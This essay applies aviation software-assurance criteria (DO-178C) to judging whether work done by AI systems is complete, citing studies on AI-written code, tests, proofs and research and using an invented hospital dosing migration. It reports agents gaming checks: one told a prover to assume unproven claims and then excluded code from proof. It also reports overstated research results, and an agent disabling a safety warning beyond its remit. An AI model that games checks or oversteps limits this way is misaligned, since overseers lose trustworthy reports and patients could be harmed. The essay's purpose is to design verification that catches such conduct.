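An AI system can be a component of an airplane, but it can also do the work of the people who build one, such as writing the program, proving a theorem about it, or moving the records it depends on. Somebody then has to judge whether the work is finished. DO-178C gives criteria for judging this when human teams do the work, and it relies on five conditions: a finite list of requirements, a fixed product, independent checking, a structure that lets reviewers trace each part to a purpose, and disclosure of known defects. A separate safety assessment checks the requirements themselves for mistakes.

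### Code and tests for certified software

If an AI system writes the spoiler software, the result is still an ordinary program. The requirements are the same, and engineers can measure coverage with the same tools.

Early results were poor. Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems, in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*. Each program was 52 to 69 lines long and broke the rules 13 to 67 times. Newer models do well on small, precisely specified programs. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 specifications for three small services, each with ten requirements. Its programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs.

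AI-written tests have more obvious gaps. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models write 14,320 tests for complex Java functions. About 80 per cent ran successfully, but those tests tried a missing ("null") input in only 34.8 per cent of the cases that called for one, and a negative number in 23.8 per cent. Exception handlers scored 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the tests checked each kind of branch. Functional tests on the HETE-2 satellite had the same weakness. A model writing tests for the spoilers might likewise test speeds of 40 and 130 knots but not a failed sensor.

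Tests that run may also fall well short of MC/DC. In *Leveraging AI for MC/DC Unit Test Case Generation in Safety-Critical Systems*, Dorin (2026) found that models struggle with unusual code and can produce incorrect MC/DC coverage. Dorin warned that people tend to mistake a confident answer for a correct one, but considered the method reliable if people supervise it and use conventional analysis tools.

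A test suite with high coverage can also contain useless tests. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models*, Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 225 tests from a diagram of a banking website. The tests followed all 144 links in the diagram, but only 46 passed. When a test reached an impossible step, the scoring program restarted it from a known point and still counted its valid steps.

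### Why AI-written tests should also start from requirements

DO-178C's rule against deriving tests from code matters at least as much when an AI system writes the tests. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) collected faulty AI-written solutions to small programming problems, each with a set of tests that missed the fault. They then asked a model to add tests, giving it either the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked or the task description with the untested requirements marked.

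| Guidance given to the model | Faults the new tests ran into | Faults they detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unexecuted code, HumanEval+ (88 faults) | 54 | 16 |
| Untested requirements, HumanEval+ | 81 | 43 |
| Unexecuted code, LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | 35 | 16 |
| Untested requirements, LiveCodeBench | 52 | 39 |

With guidance from the code, the new tests reached 54 of the HumanEval+ faults, but for 38 of these no test had an expected result that exposed the fault. Tambon and colleagues explain that guidance from the code focuses the model on what the program does, and guidance from the prompt on what it should do.

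To find untested requirements, their program splits the task description into single requirements and asks a model whether a test follows from the description. It then increases the model's attention to one requirement at a time. If this raises the model's confidence that the test fits by enough, the program counts that requirement as covered. Because this is a statistical signal rather than a recorded link, it could suggest gaps to an analyst but could not replace requirements coverage analysis. The experiments also used short programming problems, not industrial specifications.

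Tools that generate tests from written requirements are not yet a complete solution. Folorunsho and Reza (2026), in *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements*, reviewed 26 studies and found no approach that met all six of their quality criteria. The criteria include traceability and control of hallucinated tests, which are fluent but do not match the requirement.

### When the AI tool needs qualification

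In its September 2026 paper for regulators, EASA suggested a rule for AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output without such a check in a safety-related activity, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. For the spoiler software, the rule would probably work like this:

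| What the AI tool does | Who or what checks the output | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Writes source code | Independent reviewers, requirements-based tests and coverage analysis | Probably not needed |
| Writes tests from HLR-1 to HLR-3 | An engineer compares every test and expected result with the requirement | Probably not needed |
| Writes tests that go straight into use | Nobody | Needed |
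| Decides that a coverage gap is harmless | Nobody, unless an engineer repeats the analysis | Needed |

Qualifying a general-purpose language model would be difficult because somebody would have to state what the model must do on the project, show that it does so, and reassess it whenever the supplier releases a new version. It is more practical for the AI tool to produce the work and for people or conventional qualified tools to check it.

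That limits how much time AI can save. In the spoiler budget, writing code took 40 of 620 days. If half of the 160 days for low-level tests is spent writing and debugging them, an AI tool that did this work and wrote the code with no staff time would save 120 days, or 19 per cent. To save more, AI systems would have to take over some of the checking too.

It is uncertain whether a second AI system is independent enough to do that. Sion and April planted 46 faults in reference versions of their three services. The builder's tests of its own program detected 85.1 per cent of them on average. A fresh session of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, detected 95.4 per cent. It wrote tests from the specification first and added more after seeing the code. GPT-5.5, from a different company, detected 85.1 per cent in the same role, though it may simply have been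 the weaker tester.

The fresh session's advantage came from 11 of the 46 faults, and it shows only that the fresh session tested more thoroughly. Since the builder's programs were all correct, the study could not show whether two sessions of one model would misread a specification in the same way. Separate human teams often fail on the same difficult inputs, so a project should not assume that two copies of a model are independent.

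### Work that a machine can check

Proofs in Lean meet all five conditions, even if an AI system wrote them. Lean is a language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The requirement is a single statement, the theorem. The proof is a fixed text, and the kernel checks it without relying on its author. Each step traces back to a definition, an earlier theorem or an axiom. Disclosure is automatic because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list shows whether the author skipped a step with the placeholder `sorry`.

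Nobody needs to trust the AI system or know how it found the proof, but people still have to check that the theorem and its definitions mean what they intended. Mathematicians have usually studied the wording of a famous conjecture for decades, while the specification for new software may have been written last week. If a contract for `spoiler_command` mistakenly required a wheel speed both below 0 and above 72 knots, no input would satisfy it, and a prover would accept any code.

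*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents writing security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for proof. A prover confirmed all 49,280 claims it had to check. For most components, these claims stated only that run-time errors such as overflow could not occur, not that the component computed the right result.

Real defects survived the proofs. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the two sides appeared to connect normally. The mistake was found when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a separately written program. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, one routine was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes. It passed every proof, as well as the published test values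 for that size, and only the test values for larger sizes exposed the error.

The agent also weakened the check. When it could not prove some claims, it instructed the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp then instructed it not to do this, but it began excluding code from proof instead. Automatically banning exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be excluded. A reviewer therefore has to look at what the prover was told to check as well as its result.

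### Research and running operations

Open-ended research lacks a finite list of requirements, since part of the job is deciding what to look for. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups. The evaluators could compare those results with the human method, but someone who commissions new research usually has nothing similar to compare against, so an overstated report is harder to recognise.

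A detailed marking scheme can supply some of the missing requirements. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. This score is a useful measure of capability, but it would not count as completion under DO-178C. A level A team that met 65 per cent of its 71 objectives would have met 46 and would need to resolve the other 25 with the authority.

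Hong and colleagues also point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason scores can differ from performance on real work. Success on proofs and programming is therefore weak evidence that an unchecked research report is sound.

Completion criteria can govern how an AI agent reports its research. The people commissioning the research could fix the hypothesis, measurements and analysis in advance, and require a link from every claim to a stored result and a list of all failed runs. These requirements would make overstatement easier to catch, but they would not show that the question was worth asking or that the agent had found the best answer.

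These criteria are harder to apply to operations, because running a hospital pharmacy or a power grid has no finished product. The closest equivalents are the protections around a neural network in an aircraft: a stated range of conditions, a monitor, and a safe way to hand over control when conditions fall outside that range.

### An agent moves a hospital's dosing records

Much high-stakes work falls between a proof and a research project. In an invented example, a hospital tells an AI agent to move 48,000 active dosing records from an old system to a new one. The old system stores each dose with a typed unit, such as "250 mcg" (micrograms), while the new one stores drug weights in milligrams. Confusing the two units would make a dose a thousand times too large or too small.

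Pharmacists and doctors first work out what could harm patients, then write the requirements. The tests come from the requirements, and the hospital records the expected results before the agent starts.

| Requirement | Tests |
|---|---|
| R1. Every active record shall end up exactly once in either the new system or a queue for a pharmacist. | M1: match the record numbers of all 48,000 |
| R2. Each converted dose shall equal the old dose exactly. | M2: recalculate every converted dose with a separately written program. M3: trial doses of 250 mcg and 1 g, expected 0.25 mg and 1,000 mg |
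| R3. A record with a missing or unrecognised unit shall go to the queue unconverted. | M4: trial records with a blank unit and a misspelt one, expected in the queue |
| R4. The agent shall change nothing except the new dosing table and the queue. | M5: compare all other tables and settings before and after |
| R5 (derived). A dose per kilogram of body weight shall stay per kilogram. | M6: a trial dose of 5 mg/kg, expected unchanged |

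R5 arises during the work, when the agent finds that some doses depend on body weight. Multiplying by the patient's recorded weight would produce a valid number, but a child's dose would then not change as the child grew. The choice looks technical, but it affects doses, so it has to go back to the clinicians, just as the filter for a flickering gear sensor had to go back to the safety assessors.

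**Checking every record.** M1 compares record numbers because the totals would still match if one record were lost and another duplicated. A sample would also be weak evidence. If a reviewer checked 300 random records and found no errors, up to about 1 per cent of all records, or 480, could still be wrong at 95 per cent confidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) includes a prompt for this problem. Before a verifier accepts a criterion containing a word such as "every", a model checks whether the evidence covers all cases or only some.

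A trial migration could succeed without including any of the rare records with a missing unit, leaving R3 untested, so M4 is designed to exercise R3. *Skill Coverage* (2026) likewise treats whether an agent achieved the outcome separately from which of its documented behaviours the trial exercised.

**Fixing the product.** The agent should write a conversion program rather than convert the records one at a time by its own judgement. A language model can respond differently to the same input, which is why Sion and April ran each of their services five times. Even an agent that handled 98 per cent of the dosing records correctly would get 960 wrong. A conversion program treats identical records the same way, and the hospital can keep it under configuration control and measure its coverage. If the code for grams never ran during the tests, coverage analysis would show it.

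**Tracing every change.** The database's log for the migration might contain these entries:

| Change | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 47,310 records to the new dosing table | R1, R2, R5 | M1, M2, M3, M6 |
| Sent 640 records to the queue | R1, R3 | M1, M4 |
| Switched off the new system's warning about duplicate orders | None | M5 failed |

The agent switched off the warning because it was slowing the import. Every converted dose is correct, but a nurse could later give a drug twice. No requirement accounts for the change, so it stands out, just as the forgotten 99.9-knot line did in the spoiler software.

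The log has to come from the database, not the agent. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, the checker can use an agent's completion message to decide what to inspect further, but the message alone cannot establish that the agent met a requirement. If several agents share the work, the log must also show which agent took each action and who delegated it, as *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends.

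When several agents share the work, it can be unclear which of them should check it, so the hospital should make one named pharmacist responsible for M1 to M6, with help from a separate verifying agent if needed. Sion and April recommend that the system doing the work be unable to start, configure or stop that agent.

**Listing open problems.** Before the wards switch over, the approver needs a list like this one:

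- Fifty records are in neither the new system nor the queue, because doctors were editing them when the program tried to copy them.
- The 640 records in the queue await a pharmacist's decision.
- The duplicate-order warning is off. Someone must restore it and repeat M5.
- Nobody has tested what happens if a doctor changes a dose during the switchover, because the test system had no live users.

The first entry is the kind of obstacle an agent may leave out of its report. The hospital doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention it, because M1 identifies the 50 missing records.

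The last entry has no failed test, so a careless approver might treat it as passed. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) describes software that, by default, does not count a requirement as met while any evidence for it is inconclusive. Sion and April similarly propose a report that lists what nobody has verified and leaves the decision to a person.

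### Bounded services, and what can still go wrong

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a general case for organising AI work in this way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a collection of AI services, each delivering a bounded result in a bounded time with bounded resources, could be as capable as the single agent with broad abilities and long-term goals that many discussions of advanced AI had assumed. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep extending its range without any single agent that did everything.

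The safety argument is that a service for converting dosing records needs no goals beyond that task, and people can inspect its results before the next step begins. Drexler also thought that AI systems could check one another without colluding if they differed in knowledge and roles. Completion criteria suit such services because a bounded task can have a finite list of requirements.

The list may still omit something important. Suppose doctors had typed allergy warnings into a comment field in the old dosing records. R1 to R5 do not mention comments, so the agent could lose every warning and still pass every test. AI systems can help find such omissions. When Sion and April had a verifier work from the specification before seeing the code, it raised at least one open question in 91 per cent of runs. But no verifier raised the question of whether an administrator could read every user's documents,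 which the researchers had left open on purpose. Aviation has the same difficulty with requirements, although decades of accident investigations have improved its lists.

Side effects are easier to control inside a database than outside it. M5 works because the hospital can list every table and setting and compare them before and after. No such list exists for the effects of an agent's emails, supply purchases and phone calls to patients. The hospital can withhold permission for these actions, which makes the agent safer but less useful. It can also require a person to approve each one, although a person who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them.

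Another objection is that writing the requirements and tests for a small task can take longer than the task itself. AI systems are reducing some of this time. Philipp compared six hours of supervising an agent on FrodoKEM with the six weeks a junior developer needed for a similar program and proof. From that single comparison, he estimated a 20- to 40-fold saving in supervision. Somebody still has to check the specification, and false alarms also take time. In Sion and April's study, the fresh session's tests would initially have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, partly because of a mistake in the researchers' test equipment. After they corrected it, the tests would still have blocked eight. The full procedure therefore makes most sense where a mistake could injure someone or the same task will recur many times.

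The most serious difficulty is that an AI system may try to pass a check without meeting the requirement behind it, as Philipp's agent did when it told the prover to assume what it could not prove. DO-178C guards mainly against mistakes and carelessness, but a system trained to pass may get past a check in ways the check's designers never considered. Limiting the system's time and resources gives it fewer opportunities to do this but does not remove the incentive.

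Sion and April propose hiding the verifier's tests from the builder and showing it only the examples it got wrong. In the hospital, the agent should not see the trial records for M3 and M4, since it could write special cases for them. M2 is harder to defeat because it recalculates every converted dose, so a conversion program passes only if every dose is right. This works only if the agent cannot alter M2 or the old records M2 uses.
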